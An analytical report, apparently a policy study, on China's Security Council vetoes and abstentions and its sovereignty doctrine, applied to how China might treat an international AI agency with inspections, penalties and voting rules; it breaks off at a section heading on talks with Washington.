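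The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Explanation of Vote by China's Permanent Representative to the UN* (2026) gives Fu's reasons for the veto. He said the draft did not address the cause of the crisis, which in China's view was the illegal attack on Iran. He objected to its "one-sided condemnation", to the use of armed escorts and to its description of the situation as a threat to international peace and security. Under the Charter, that description can allow the Council to take binding measures, including force. The United States was threatening to escalate the war at the time, and Fu feared that governments would use the text as legal cover for military operations the Council had not approved.

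He named Libya and the Red Sea as mistakes the Council should not repeat. In January 2024, the Council had noted the right of states to defend their ships against attacks in the Red Sea by the Houthis, an armed group that controls much of Yemen. China abstained, and American and British air strikes on Yemen began the next day.

China called both the March resolution and the April draft unbalanced but vetoed only the second, so one-sided blame was probably not enough on its own to cause a veto. The escorts and the risk of a wider war explain the difference better. Non-interference explains little here, because the strait is an international shipping route and Fu said that China did not support Iran's blockade or its attacks on Gulf states.

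Bahrain's foreign minister replied that the veto signaled to the world that threats to international waterways could go unanswered. China preferred a Russian draft that called on all parties to stop fighting. When that draft failed to pass in March, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs described it as "principled and balanced".

### The panel on Iran sanctions

Of the drafts China has vetoed, the September 2026 draft on Iran comes closest to dealing with verification. It would have kept the panel of experts working until September 2027. The panel would have gathered evidence of sanctions violations, including by companies and governments outside Iran. Lederer reports that the sanctions freeze Iranian assets abroad, prohibit arms deals and penalise work on ballistic missiles. Inspecting Iran's nuclear sites is the job of the International Atomic Energy Agency, not the panel.

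The dispute went back to the 2015 nuclear deal, in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. China voted for resolution 2231, in which the Council endorsed the deal and set up an unusual mechanism known as snapback. If a party to the deal reported serious violations by Iran, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and no permanent member could veto their return.

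Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran in August 2025. A draft resolution to keep the sanctions lifted won only four votes, including those of China and Russia, according to the United Nations, and the sanctions returned on 27 September. China and Russia refused to recognise their return, arguing that the European governments had used the mechanism improperly and that resolution 2231 had expired on 18 October 2025.

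In China Daily's *China, Russia veto Iran sanctions panel extension at UN* (2026), Fu explains the veto by saying that the Council "has ended its consideration of the Iranian nuclear issue" and that forcing the sanctions back would damage both diplomacy and the Council's unity. Xinhua's *中方反对在安理会强推恢复对伊朗制裁* ("China opposes forcing the restoration of sanctions on Iran through the Security Council", 2026) reports the same speech. China argued that the sanctions no longer existed, so a panel had nothing to monitor. Neither report contains any objection to expert monitoring in itself.

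China has treated other monitoring bodies differently. In February 2026 the Council unanimously renewed the team that monitors sanctions connected with Afghanistan, and China's foreign ministry welcomed the renewal. In 2024 China abstained when Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel monitoring sanctions on North Korea. These votes suggest that China judges a monitoring body mainly by the sanctions it monitors, so the Iran veto is weak evidence that China would oppose monitoring in an AI agency whose legal basis it had accepted.

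The US delegation accused Russia and China of wanting "to stifle reporting that implicates their own activities", according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). France argued that snapback had legally restored the panel, as the UN Secretary-General had acknowledged, and that the Council therefore had to renew the panel's mandate.

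The American charge is plausible, since experts who trace Iranian purchases might well name Chinese companies, but it is hard to test. The North Korea panel had named Chinese companies and ships for years, but China's abstention in 2024 is little evidence either way, because Russia's veto was enough to end the panel. If the charge is right, China would care about an AI agency's power to publish its findings as well as its power to enter buildings.

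The veto also shows how a permanent member can weaken penalties that it could not prevent. China had no veto over the return of the sanctions, but the panel needed a new mandate, which required a vote. The United States said it would now concentrate on appointing a chair for the sanctions committee, which suggests that the committee still had none a year after snapback. Automatic penalties in an AI treaty could be weakened in the same way if the monitoring staff's mandate needed regular renewal by a body in which China had a veto.

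### Which objections fit non-interference?

Sorting the vetoes by China's main objection requires some judgment, because its ambassadors usually raised several. The table puts each joint veto since 2007 in one group, adds the two vetoes over Taiwan, and leaves out the two votes of 1972.

| Main objection | Vetoes | Does non-interference explain them? |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure over domestic politics | Myanmar 2007, Syria February 2012, Venezuela 2019 | Yes |
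| Sanctions | Zimbabwe 2008, Syria October 2011, July 2012 and 2017, North Korea 2022 | Mostly for the first three, partly for Syria 2017, not for North Korea |
| International courts | Syria 2014 | Yes |
| Lack of government consent | Syria December 2019 and two in July 2020 | Yes |
| One-sided or unsuitable terms | Syria 2016 and September 2019, Gaza 2023 and 2024 | Partly for Syria, not for Gaza |
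| Use of force | Hormuz 2026 | No |
| Monitoring of disputed sanctions | Iran 2026 | No |
| Relations with Taiwan | Guatemala 1997, Macedonia 1999 | No, because both governments wanted the UN missions |

Non-interference explains ten of the eighteen joint vetoes well and three in part. It does not explain the other five, which are all the vetoes China has cast since 2020. Much of this change is due to the subjects of the draft resolutions. Most of the earlier drafts concerned how a government treated people on its own territory, while the later ones concerned missiles, wars between states or territories, and a nuclear programme already covered by a treaty. China's principles may therefore not have changed, but someone relying only on non-interference would not have predicted any of the five later vetoes.

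The United States wrote four of those five drafts and supported the fifth. When China explained its votes, it repeatedly accused Washington of causing or prolonging the crisis. Rivalry with the United States may therefore explain China's recent vetoes better than concern for sovereignty does, although five votes are too few to be sure. An AI agency would deal with a technology in which the two countries compete directly.

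The two Taiwan vetoes are a more serious problem for the idea that China consistently defends other countries' sovereignty. China blocked the missions in Guatemala and Macedonia against the wishes of the host governments. Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China, so it could say it was defending its own sovereignty, but it put that claim ahead of the host states' consent.

### The charge that China shields its partners

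Western governments have accused China of protecting friendly regimes since the early Syria vetoes. In February 2012 the American ambassador, Susan Rice, said members who blocked action had sold out the Syrian people "to shield a craven tyrant". Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2012) called the same vetoes a betrayal, noting that the draft resolution urged Syria to cooperate with a UN inquiry and Arab League observers. Britain accused China and Russia of shielding Iran after the panel vote in 2026. The United States made the same accusation about Hormuz in the General Assembly, according to the United Nations' *UN / Strait of Hormuz Veto*.

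China denies that it acts for its own advantage. China Daily's *China explains veto on Iran sanctions panel at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that China's deputy ambassador, Sun Lei, said China used the veto with the "utmost caution" and had "no selfish interests" in the Iranian nuclear issue. Sun added that Iran should keep its promise not to develop nuclear weapons. According to China Daily (2026), Fu went further about the Hormuz veto, saying it had prevented the war from spreading and helped bring about a temporary ceasefire. A ceasefire did follow the veto, but other diplomacy also took place after it, and fighting had resumed by September.

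The pattern of targets supports the critics. Sixteen of the eighteen joint vetoes benefited the governments of Myanmar, Zimbabwe, Syria, Venezuela, North Korea or Iran, all of which were on good terms with Beijing. The other two concerned Gaza. But Western members wrote most of the drafts and rarely proposed measures against their own allies, so they often targeted governments that had turned to China for support. A sincere defender of non-interference would therefore have cast many of the same votes.

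China also limits how far it protects its partners. It let the Council condemn Iran in March 2026, and it supported sanctions on North Korea for more than a decade. It seems more willing to accept criticism of a partner, or penalties it has helped negotiate, than measures that might bring down the partner's government or widen a war.

Whatever its motives, China was almost always deciding how far the Council could intrude on other countries. No Council draft has proposed measures against China since it took its seat in 1971. An AI agency would send inspectors to China itself, which would have its own companies and military secrets to protect.

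## Which intrusive measures has China allowed?

China has let the Security Council impose sanctions on North Korea and Iran, refer Sudan and Libya to the International Criminal Court, and authorise air strikes on Libya. It voted for some of these measures and abstained on others, often after stating its objections. When no other permanent member is going to veto a draft, a Chinese abstention is good evidence that China will tolerate the measure, because China could have blocked it alone.

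### Darfur

In 2003 rebels in Darfur, in western Sudan, rose against the government, and the army and allied militias responded by attacking civilians. China regarded the conflict as an internal affair for Sudan to solve with help from regional organisations, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *China’s Voting Behavior in the UN Security Council*. China still abstained on five resolutions about Darfur between July 2004 and April 2006, most of which called for travel bans or financial sanctions.

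The most intrusive of the five measures referred Darfur to the International Criminal Court in March 2005. Sudan had not joined the court and opposed the referral. The UN Security Council adopted *Security Council resolution 1593 (2005)* with eleven votes in favour, including Russia's, and four abstentions, including China's. China's ambassador, Wang Guangya, said he would have preferred trials in Sudanese courts and objected to the court acting against a non-member without its agreement. The United States also abstained, because of its own objections to the court. To satisfy Washington, the sponsors had exempted peacekeepers from non-member countries other than Sudan from the court's jurisdiction, which also protected any Chinese troops. In 2009 the court issued an arrest warrant for Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir. China ignored the warrant and received him in Beijing two years later.

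China was stricter about troops. In August 2006 the Council authorised a UN force for Darfur and "invited" Sudan to consent. China abstained again, because it wanted Sudan's consent first. Sudan refused, and the force never deployed.

China then helped obtain that consent. Wang took part in the November 2006 talks in Addis Ababa that produced a compromise, a joint force of the UN and the African Union. President Hu Jintao raised Darfur with Bashir in Khartoum in February 2007, and in May China appointed a special envoy. Sudan accepted the joint force in June. It is hard to say how much China influenced that decision, since African governments and the United States were also pressing Sudan. Activists were pressing China too, and had begun calling the 2008 Beijing Games the "Genocide Olympics".

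The Council authorised the joint force unanimously on 31 July 2007, with Wang in the chair. Qatar's ambassador said that Sudan had explicitly asked for the resolution and that the sponsors had accepted some of Sudan's concerns in the last hours before the vote (UN Security Council, *5727th meeting*, 2007). The sponsors had already dropped a threat of sanctions and the power to seize illegal weapons. Britain still warned that "consequences will follow" if the parties did not comply.

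Wang called the three-way arrangement between the UN, the African Union and Sudan "the political prerequisite" for the resolution, according to an American diplomatic cable in Scoop's *Cablegate*. The diplomats suspected that Sudan had arranged for its friends to say this and would use it to obstruct the force. Sudan later rejected several non-African units and held up equipment. By making consent a condition, China gave Sudan leverage over the mission both before and after the vote.

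### Sanctions on North Korea and Iran

Neither North Korea nor Iran consented to the sanctions that China supported. After North Korea's first nuclear test in October 2006, China voted for an arms embargo and a ban on trade connected with nuclear weapons and missiles. The resolution also called on states to inspect North Korean cargo, though Wang Guangya, China's UN ambassador, said that China did not approve of such inspections. In 2016, after more tests, China voted to require every state to inspect all cargo passing through its territory to or from North Korea.

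China also protected its own trade with North Korea, though less and less over time. In March 2016 the Council banned North Korean coal exports but exempted sales for "livelihood" purposes. China was the main buyer, and its imports rose that year. The Council capped the trade in November 2016 and banned it in August 2017. When the United States sought a full oil embargo that September, the Council limited oil supplies instead, and China kept sending crude through its pipeline.

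China voted for all four rounds of sanctions on Iran between 2006 and 2010. The last round passed despite opposition from Brazil and Turkey, which had just negotiated a nuclear fuel deal with Tehran. It banned sales of heavy weapons, called for inspections of suspicious cargo and created the panel of experts whose renewal China vetoed in 2026. It did not restrict the oil and gas trade, in which China had large interests. China said the sanctions should not hurt ordinary Iranians or disrupt normal trade.

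These votes are probably the closest precedent in the Council for penalties in an AI agency. Both countries had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, although North Korea had announced its withdrawal in 2003, and the International Atomic Energy Agency had reported both to the Council. China accepted economic penalties against two friendly governments, over a dangerous technology, without their consent. It also helped write the terms, and on North Korea it usually negotiated the text with the United States before the rest of the Council saw it.

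The Council created the North Korea panel of experts in 2009. China voted to renew it every year through 2023, although the panel's reports named Chinese companies. On 28 March 2024 thirteen members voted for another year, China abstained and Russia vetoed the renewal. By then the panel was looking into Russian purchases of North Korean weapons. Russia had demanded an expiry date for the sanctions themselves, an idea China supported in its statement. The sanctions stayed in force, but the panel closed at the end of April.

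China's earlier votes to renew the panel are better evidence than its 2024 abstention that it can tolerate outside monitoring. China also abstained in August 2023, when Russia alone vetoed the renewal of sanctions on Mali and the panel that monitored them. Mali's government had asked for the sanctions to end, so China could have justified a no vote on grounds of sovereignty.

### Libya in 2011

In February 2011 forces loyal to Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, fired on protesters. On 26 February the UN Security Council unanimously imposed an arms embargo, travel bans and asset freezes, and referred Libya to the International Criminal Court. In the record of the Council's *6491st meeting* (2011), China's ambassador, Li Baodong, explains his vote in only one sentence, saying he had taken into account "the special situation in Libya" and the views of Arab and African countries.

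China had abstained when the Council referred Darfur to the same court. One difference was that Libya's own diplomats at the UN had turned against Gaddafi. They pleaded for a resolution, and Libya's ambassador wrote to the Council in support of the measures. India and Nigeria mentioned his letter when they explained their votes, but Li did not. The letter hardly amounted to consent from the government in Tripoli, but it made it awkward to oppose the measures in the name of Libya's sovereignty. Russia pointed out that the resolution did not authorize the use of force.

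Three weeks later the Council did allow it. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Approves ‘No-Fly Zone’ over Libya* (2011), the new resolution banned flights over Libya and authorised states to take "all necessary measures" to protect civilians, except sending an occupation force. It passed with ten votes in favour, one more than it needed. China, Russia, Brazil, Germany and India abstained.

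Li said that China opposed the use of force while peaceful means remained and that its specific questions about the text had gone unanswered. He said China let the resolution pass out of regard for what the Arab League and the African Union wanted. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Jiang Yu's Remarks on the Adoption of UNSC Resolution* (2011) gives the same reason. Vice Foreign Minister Fu Ying also cited the Arab League, which she said "had very strong feelings about this", according to a news report republished by Equipo Nizkor, a human rights group.

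Regional support was less solid than Li suggested. The Arab League had asked for a no-fly zone, but a week before the vote the African Union had rejected foreign military intervention. All three African members of the Council voted for the resolution anyway. Brazil thought the resolution went further than even the Arab League had asked. In June an African Union committee complained to the Council that others had pushed it aside, according to the United Nations' *Repertoire of the Practice of the Security Council*.

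China's interests did not clearly favour either side in Libya. According to a study published by LSE, China had to evacuate 36,000 workers and managers from the country, and it soon opened contacts with the rebels while still dealing with Gaddafi's government.

### What China said about Libya afterwards

American and European forces began bombing on 19 March, and China's foreign ministry expressed regret the next day. Within days it accused them of going beyond the resolution. Shine's *China calls for an immediate cease-fire* quotes ministry spokeswoman Jiang Yu as saying the "original intent" had been to protect Libyans and that China opposed the "wanton use of armed force".

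The analyst Yun Sun (2011) argued at the end of March, in *China's Acquiescence on UNSCR 1973*, that the abstention did not mean China had softened its principles. She wrote that Beijing saw Libya as further proof that the West used humanitarian intervention to remove unfriendly governments, and she expected China's opposition to the campaign to grow. The rebels took Tripoli in August with NATO's air support, and Gaddafi was dead by the end of October.

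The clearest Chinese statements linking Libya to Syria came in February 2012, just after China's second Syria veto. *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, called Libya "a negative case study" and accused NATO of abusing the no-fly resolution, according to a Reuters report in Arabian Business. Guo Xian'gang, a researcher at a government think tank in Beijing, told Reuters that Western powers had exceeded the UN mandate after China chose not to veto it. He said China and Russia were therefore "more resolute this time".

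A party newspaper and a government researcher are good sources on how Beijing wanted people to understand the veto, and they make the link to Libya more believable than timing alone does. But they were also defending an unpopular vote, and Libya gave them a respectable reason for it. If China did learn a lesson from Libya, it was a limited one. In December 2012 China voted to authorise an African-led force in Mali, whose government had asked for help. In November 2025 it abstained on an American resolution authorising an international force in Gaza. China complained that the text was vague, but the Palestinian Authority and several Arab governments supported the resolution.

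China's main complaint about Libya was that a few governments had decided for themselves what a broad mandate allowed. It might object to an AI agency for the same reason if the agency let national governments carry out inspections or impose penalties on its behalf under loosely worded rules.

### Myanmar in 2022

China vetoed a resolution on Myanmar in 2007 but let a fairly similar one pass on 21 December 2022. Britain drafted the second resolution after the army overthrew the elected government in February 2021. It demanded an end to violence and urged the army to release all political prisoners, including Aung San Suu Kyi, but contained no sanctions or arms embargo. Twelve members voted for it, and China, India and Russia abstained.

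China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, said there was no quick fix for Myanmar and that the Council should have issued a statement instead of a resolution. The Council adopts such statements by consensus, and they carry less weight. Zhang also complained that the sponsors had not fully addressed China's concerns about the text.

Myanmar's neighbours had changed their position since 2007, when China could say that none of them considered Myanmar a threat. In April 2021 the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) agreed on a peace plan with Myanmar's military leader, who then largely ignored it. The 2022 resolution backed that plan, so a Chinese veto would have damaged ASEAN's diplomacy as well as Britain's.

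### Which conditions recur?

Four conditions recur in these cases: the consent of the government concerned, support from the regional organisation, a narrow mandate, and exemptions that protect China's interests. The table omits the 2024 vote on the North Korea panel, which Russia's veto decided.

| Measure | China's vote | Government's consent | Regional support | Limits and exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
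| Darfur court referral, 2005 | Abstained | No | African Council members divided | Peacekeepers from other non-member countries exempt |
| Darfur force, 2007 | Yes | Yes | African Union | No sanctions or power to seize weapons |
| North Korea sanctions, 2006–2017 | Yes | No | No regional organisation involved | No force; shrinking exemptions for coal and oil |
| Iran sanctions, 2006–2010 | Yes | No | No regional organisation involved | No force; oil and gas trade left alone |
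| Libya sanctions and court referral, 2011 | Yes | Only from diplomats who had changed sides | Arab League and African Union condemned the violence | No force; some citizens of other non-member countries exempt |
| Libya use of force, 2011 | Abstained | No | Arab League for, African Union against | No occupation force, otherwise broad |
| Myanmar resolution, 2022 | Abstained | Not from the army | ASEAN's plan | No penalties |

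Consent is the condition closest to China's stated doctrine, but only the Darfur force clearly met it. China seems to insist on consent mainly when the UN wants to send people into a country, and much less for sanctions. This distinction would matter in an AI agency because inspectors would need to enter data centres, while members could impose trade penalties from outside.

The intrusive measures China has allowed usually had narrow mandates. The one real exception is the air campaign in Libya, which China later regretted allowing more openly than any other measure. The sanctions on North Korea and Iran, where China had the most to lose commercially, include exemptions for Chinese trade.

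China has vetoed measures that met one or two of these conditions. In 1997 it blocked UN observers for Guatemala, even though Guatemala wanted them. In February 2012 it vetoed a draft resolution on Syria that had the Arab League's support and contained no sanctions.

Russia's position may explain some of these differences. China objected to the Darfur referral, the Libya air campaign and the 2022 Myanmar resolution, and could have blocked each of them, but only by vetoing alone. When France proposed referring Syria to the International Criminal Court in 2014, Russia was ready to veto, and China joined it. China thus seems to tolerate much that it dislikes when the alternative is a lone veto, at least where Taiwan is not involved. We can't tell from the record how much sponsors had already removed from their proposals for fear of such a veto.

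Courtney Fung, a scholar of international relations, attributes China's behaviour to its concern for status, meaning its standing among countries it regards as its peers. New Books Network's *China and Intervention at the UN Security Council* summarises her 2019 book, which covers Darfur, Libya and Syria. She argues that China wants recognition from both the three Western permanent members and the developing countries. In E-International Relations' *Interview*, she calls the problem of satisfying both groups a "status dilemma". In her abstract for a talk at the Saltzman Institute of War and Peace Studies, she says that status affects China most when these groups are united and penalise it socially for holding out.

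Darfur fits this account well. African governments wanted the joint force, Western governments were pressing for it, and the Olympics made China's reputation unusually vulnerable. Libya also fits, because the Arab League's request made a veto look like a vote against the region. China's interest in Sudanese oil alone would have given it reason to shield Sudan from the court in 2005.

Syria is harder to fit into Fung's theory, because both groups largely supported the draft that China vetoed in February 2012. Fung argues that public talk of regime change also affects China's choices, and such talk was common about Syria. That is plausible, but it makes the theory less useful for prediction, because a forecaster would have to judge in advance whether China would worry more about its status or about regime change. Russia also vetoed the draft, which reduced the damage to China's standing. Fung's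 three cases don't include the sanctions on North Korea and Iran, and China's interest in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons explains why it allowed them at least as well as status does.

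## What does China mean by sovereignty and UN-centred governance, and how does it apply them to AI?

Chinese officials say sovereignty entitles a government to run its own country without outside interference and to have an equal say in making international rules. They add that states should make those rules through the UN, where almost every government has a seat. Since 2023, China has applied both sovereignty claims to AI by asking for rules that countries broadly agree on and leaving each government to supervise its own developers. None of its main statements on AI proposes international inspections or penalties.

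### The Five Principles and the UN Charter

In April 1954 China and India signed an agreement on trade with Tibet. Its preamble listed what China calls the Five Principles of Peaceful Coexistence: respect for each other's territorial integrity and sovereignty, non-aggression, non-interference in each other's internal affairs, equality and mutual benefit, and peaceful coexistence. China was then outside the UN, and some of its newly independent neighbours feared that it would support communist revolts. China offered the principles as a promise that it would not. It went on to arm rebels in Burma and fought a border war with India in 1962, but it wrote the principles into its constitution in 1982 and still treats them as the basis of its foreign policy.

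Chinese officials turn to the UN Charter for guidance on how an international organisation should vote, because the Five Principles cover only how governments treat each other. Article 2(1) bases the UN on "the sovereign equality of all its Members". Article 2(7) bars the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state", except when the Security Council takes enforcement measures, which it can do once it has found a threat to peace. This exception explains why China insisted in 2007 that Myanmar was not a threat to international peace and objected in 2026 to a draft that described the situation in the Strait of Hormuz as one.

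The Chinese government combines the two articles. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Concept Paper on the Global Governance Initiative* (2025) includes in the "essence of sovereign equality" freedom from external interference in domestic affairs, the right to choose one's own social system, and the right to take part in global decisions as equals. This goes further than the Charter, because the paper rules out interference by anyone, while Article 2(7) restrains only the UN. The paper also does not mention the article's exception for enforcement.

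Even so, non-interference would not make inspections in China unlawful if China had agreed to them, because under international law a subject stops being purely domestic once a state accepts treaty obligations about it. The doctrine would therefore matter most during negotiations over an AI treaty and in later disputes over whether the agency had exceeded its powers.

### Limits on the responsibility to protect

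China has accepted one qualification to non-interference. At a 2005 UN summit, it joined other governments in endorsing the responsibility to protect, the idea that every state must protect its people from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. Under this principle, if a government clearly fails to do so, other states may act together through the Security Council.

China had set out its conditions in a position paper a few months earlier. The paper argued that a government has the main responsibility for protecting its citizens, and that outsiders should be careful when judging whether it is able and willing to do so. It also said that any response should have the Council's authority and respect the views of the country concerned and its regional organisation. China later cited several of these conditions when it let the Council act in Darfur and Libya.

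After the Libyan war, Ruan Zongze, a researcher at the foreign ministry's think tank, proposed stricter terms for intervention, which he called "responsible protection". Only the Security Council could authorise action, no one could use the protection of civilians to overthrow a government, and the UN would supervise the states that used force and hold them to account afterwards. This was Ruan's proposal rather than official policy, but it would address China's complaint that NATO had stretched the Libya mandate. Someone who reasoned this way about an AI agency would want the agency's own staff to carry out inspections and report to all its members.

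### The Global Governance Initiative and the 2026 white paper

Xi Jinping announced the Global Governance Initiative in September 2025 as a guide to reforming international institutions. Its five "core concepts" are sovereign equality, the international rule of law, multilateralism, a people-centred approach and real results. The foreign ministry's concept paper lists AI among the areas where governance is most lacking. It calls for everyone to decide global affairs and for states to make rules for new areas "on the basis of extensive consensus".

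The ministry does not define "extensive consensus". In UN practice, consensus means that no member formally objects, which would let China block any rule it disliked. But the phrase could also mean a large majority with a few governments opposed. This ambiguity is useful to Beijing, which could accept a broad majority when it was part of one and otherwise insist on consensus.

China's government developed these ideas in *More Just and Equitable Global Governance*, a white paper its State Council Information Office published in June 2026. The paper counts nearly 160 countries and international organisations as supporters of the initiative. That figure shows that the principles are popular, but supporters can easily endorse sovereign equality without endorsing any particular voting rule.

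In the white paper, China complains that international bodies often leave matters "discussed but undecided, or decided but not implemented", and blames countries that neglect their obligations. A consensus rule can cause the same problem, since one member can block a decision. The government does not explain how it would avoid this.

On AI, the white paper calls on states to respect a "red line of security and ethics" but does not define it. It also calls for weapons to remain under human control and for countries to avoid an AI arms race. It does not mention inspecting AI developers, punishing violations or setting binding limits on models.

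The share of the UN's regular budget that China pays rose from less than 1 percent in 2000 to more than 20 percent in 2025, second only to the United States. Chatham House's *China sets out its vision for a new global order* (2026) nevertheless describes a government balancing global ambitions against financial restraint. If an AI agency charged its members in similar proportions, China would have a large stake in how the agency set its budget.

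In both the concept paper and the white paper, China promises to improve existing institutions rather than replace them. But ten months after announcing the initiative, China and 28 other countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) outside the UN. According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed WAICO as a "natural development" of China's earlier proposals.

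### Equal states and five vetoes

China's sovereignty doctrine begins with the equality of all states, which is in tension with a veto that only five of them have. Chinese officials offer several answers.

One argument is that powerful countries have greater duties. In *Deeply Understanding the Major Historical Significance of the Global Governance Initiative* (Wang Yi, 2025), the foreign minister writes that all countries are entitled to take part equally in decisions, but that major countries bear "pivotal responsibilities" for improving global governance. On this view, the veto comes with responsibilities that small states cannot fulfil. The veto's sponsors made a similar argument in San Francisco in 1945.

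China also presents itself as the developing world's representative among the five permanent members. The concept paper describes it as "a permanent member of the U.N. Security Council and the biggest developing country". The best example of China acting in this role is from 1981, when it repeatedly voted against a third term for Secretary-General Kurt Waldheim, an Austrian, and supported Salim Ahmed Salim of Tanzania. The United States blocked Salim, and the job went to Javier Pérez de Cuéllar of Peru. The Council held these ballots in private, so they don't appear in the public lists of vetoes.

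A third answer is to make the Council more representative. Wang wants developing countries, "especially small and medium-sized ones", to have more of a voice, and the white paper calls for special arrangements for Africa. Neither text proposes abolishing or limiting the veto. China could also point out that every UN member accepted both the equality of states and the veto when it signed the Charter.

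China's own complaints weaken these answers. In the white paper, China accuses "a certain major power", clearly the United States, of damaging the UN by, among other things, blocking Security Council resolutions. Yet China cast more vetoes than the United States between 2007 and 2025. Beijing seems to object to how Washington uses the veto rather than to the veto itself.

None of these answers gives China a strong claim to a veto in an AI agency. The Charter would not apply to the agency's voting rules, and the argument about representation supports more seats for developing countries. The argument from responsibility could justify a guaranteed seat for the countries with the most advanced AI, as on the Board of the International Atomic Energy Agency. But a consensus rule would fit the doctrine better than a veto or a special seat, because it would let every member block a decision, so China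 could do so without claiming a privilege.

### From the 2023 initiative to the UN's expert panel

China's first general statement on governing AI was the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023. In it, China said that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size or social system. *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* (Yaqiu Wang, 2026) quotes the initiative's call for "respecting other countries' sovereignty, strictly abiding by their laws, and accepting their legal jurisdiction". This demand covered AI products and services that cross borders, so a foreign company would have to follow Chinese law in China.

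China also said in the initiative that it supported discussing an international institution to govern AI within the UN, which is the closest Beijing has come to endorsing an AI agency. China did not say whether the institution would have inspectors or how its members would vote. It supported testing AI systems according to their level of risk but did not propose letting foreigners run the tests.

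In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries build their own AI capacity. *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu 2026) describes it as connecting AI with sustainable development and national sovereignty. The resolution passed by consensus with American support, which shows that China can build wide agreement around help for developing countries. But General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states, and this one dealt mainly with training, cooperation and access to technology, so it gives little indication of what limits China would accept on its own developers.

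A year later the Chinese government published a thirteen-point plan, available in translation as Xinhua's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Basu notes that the plan treats the UN as the "main channel" for making global rules. Yaqiu Wang adds that it calls for respect for national sovereignty and supports developing countries in pursuing AI "in line with their national conditions". The plan proposes risk testing and sharing information about threats, but it does not give any international body the power to check whether a government has carried out these proposals.

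The plan also supported two new UN bodies, which the General Assembly created without a vote in August 2025. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts who assess the evidence on AI. The other, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, brings governments together with companies, researchers and civil society groups. The panel's reports cannot prescribe policy, and neither body can inspect a developer or order a government to act. China gave up little by supporting them, so its support is weak evidence that it would accept a stronger agency. That support does suggest that China would accept outside scientists as advisers.

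### Xi's speech in Shanghai

Xi gave his fullest public speech on AI at the World AI Conference on 17 July 2026, the day after WAICO's founding agreement was signed. In the official transcript, *Full text* (Xi, 2026), he asks countries to coordinate their development strategies, rules and technical standards and to form a "consensus-based global governance framework at an early date". He calls the UN's role "important", whereas the white paper had called it "central". The difference probably means little, because the foreign ministry was still calling the UN the main channel in September.

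Xi spoke more directly about dangerous AI than he had before. He wanted laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems to keep AI under human control. He did not say whether these should be national or international, and he proposed no inspections, penalties or binding limits. He also asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, a phrase Chinese officials often use about American restrictions on selling chips to China.

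In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of comments by specialists, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes that this was Xi's first known mention of "loss of control" as a risk specific to AI. She doubts he meant exactly what Western safety researchers mean by the term. In Chinese policy, keeping AI controllable can also refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. China could therefore join an agency whose treaty required only "human control" without agreeing with other members on what that meant.

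Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group links the change to the progress of Chinese models. She says Chinese officials thought the risks of the most advanced models were distant while China's own models lagged behind American ones, and that they now have more reason to take those risks seriously. But she says China still imposes only modest requirements on the underlying models and focuses on how people use them. If she is right, China's views on oversight could change faster than its doctrine.

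Xi also encouraged countries to share open-source AI. Chinese companies have released many of their strongest models for anyone to download and modify. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China expects Beijing to test models more strictly before release, but sees no sign yet that it will give up open source. An agency that limited such releases would therefore threaten a policy China values, even if it never inspected a Chinese data centre.

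The main statements ask for little more than cooperation between governments:

| Statement | How states should decide | Closest it comes to oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | As equals, with talks at the UN about an institution | Testing according to risk |
| General Assembly resolution, 2024 | By cooperation between sovereign states | Sharing knowledge and good practice |
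| Action Plan, 2025 | Mainly through the UN, with respect for sovereignty | Risk testing and sharing information about threats |
| White paper, June 2026 | Through the UN, by broad consensus | An undefined "red line" |
| Xi's speech, July 2026 | By consensus | Monitoring, early warning and emergency response |

### Should AI development slow down?

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, called on companies to slow the development of their most advanced models. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed. On 14 September the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, responded that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" served no one's interest, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026).

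Guo did not say whether China would slow down if American companies did. His answer sounds like a rejection of the slowdown, but he may have been objecting to the description of China as a threat. Sina's *事关AI风险，中方再回应* (2026) ("On AI risk, China responds again") reports that the journalist had also mentioned Amodei's view that a Chinese lead in AI would endanger American national security.

The next day, a journalist asked Guo to explain and to say how China assessed the danger that AI could help someone make biological weapons. Guo did not address biological weapons directly. He said that faster progress required more precise regulation and timely measures against loss of control. He also mentioned a new version of China's AI safety framework, which authorities had published the day before. He said individual countries or companies could hardly find an effective solution alone, and that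 the UN should be the main channel. He neither proposed nor ruled out international inspections.

Some of China's AI advisers have been blunter. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Gao Wen as saying at a debate in Hong Kong on 2 December that "development is paramount". Gao directs a major laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI. He wanted regulators to focus on making systems trustworthy instead of holding back the technology.

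Gao does not speak for the government, but his view fits its long-standing policy of giving development and security equal weight. It also fits China's interests as a country trying to catch up, since a slowdown that kept every country at its current level would preserve the American lead.

### Talks with Washington

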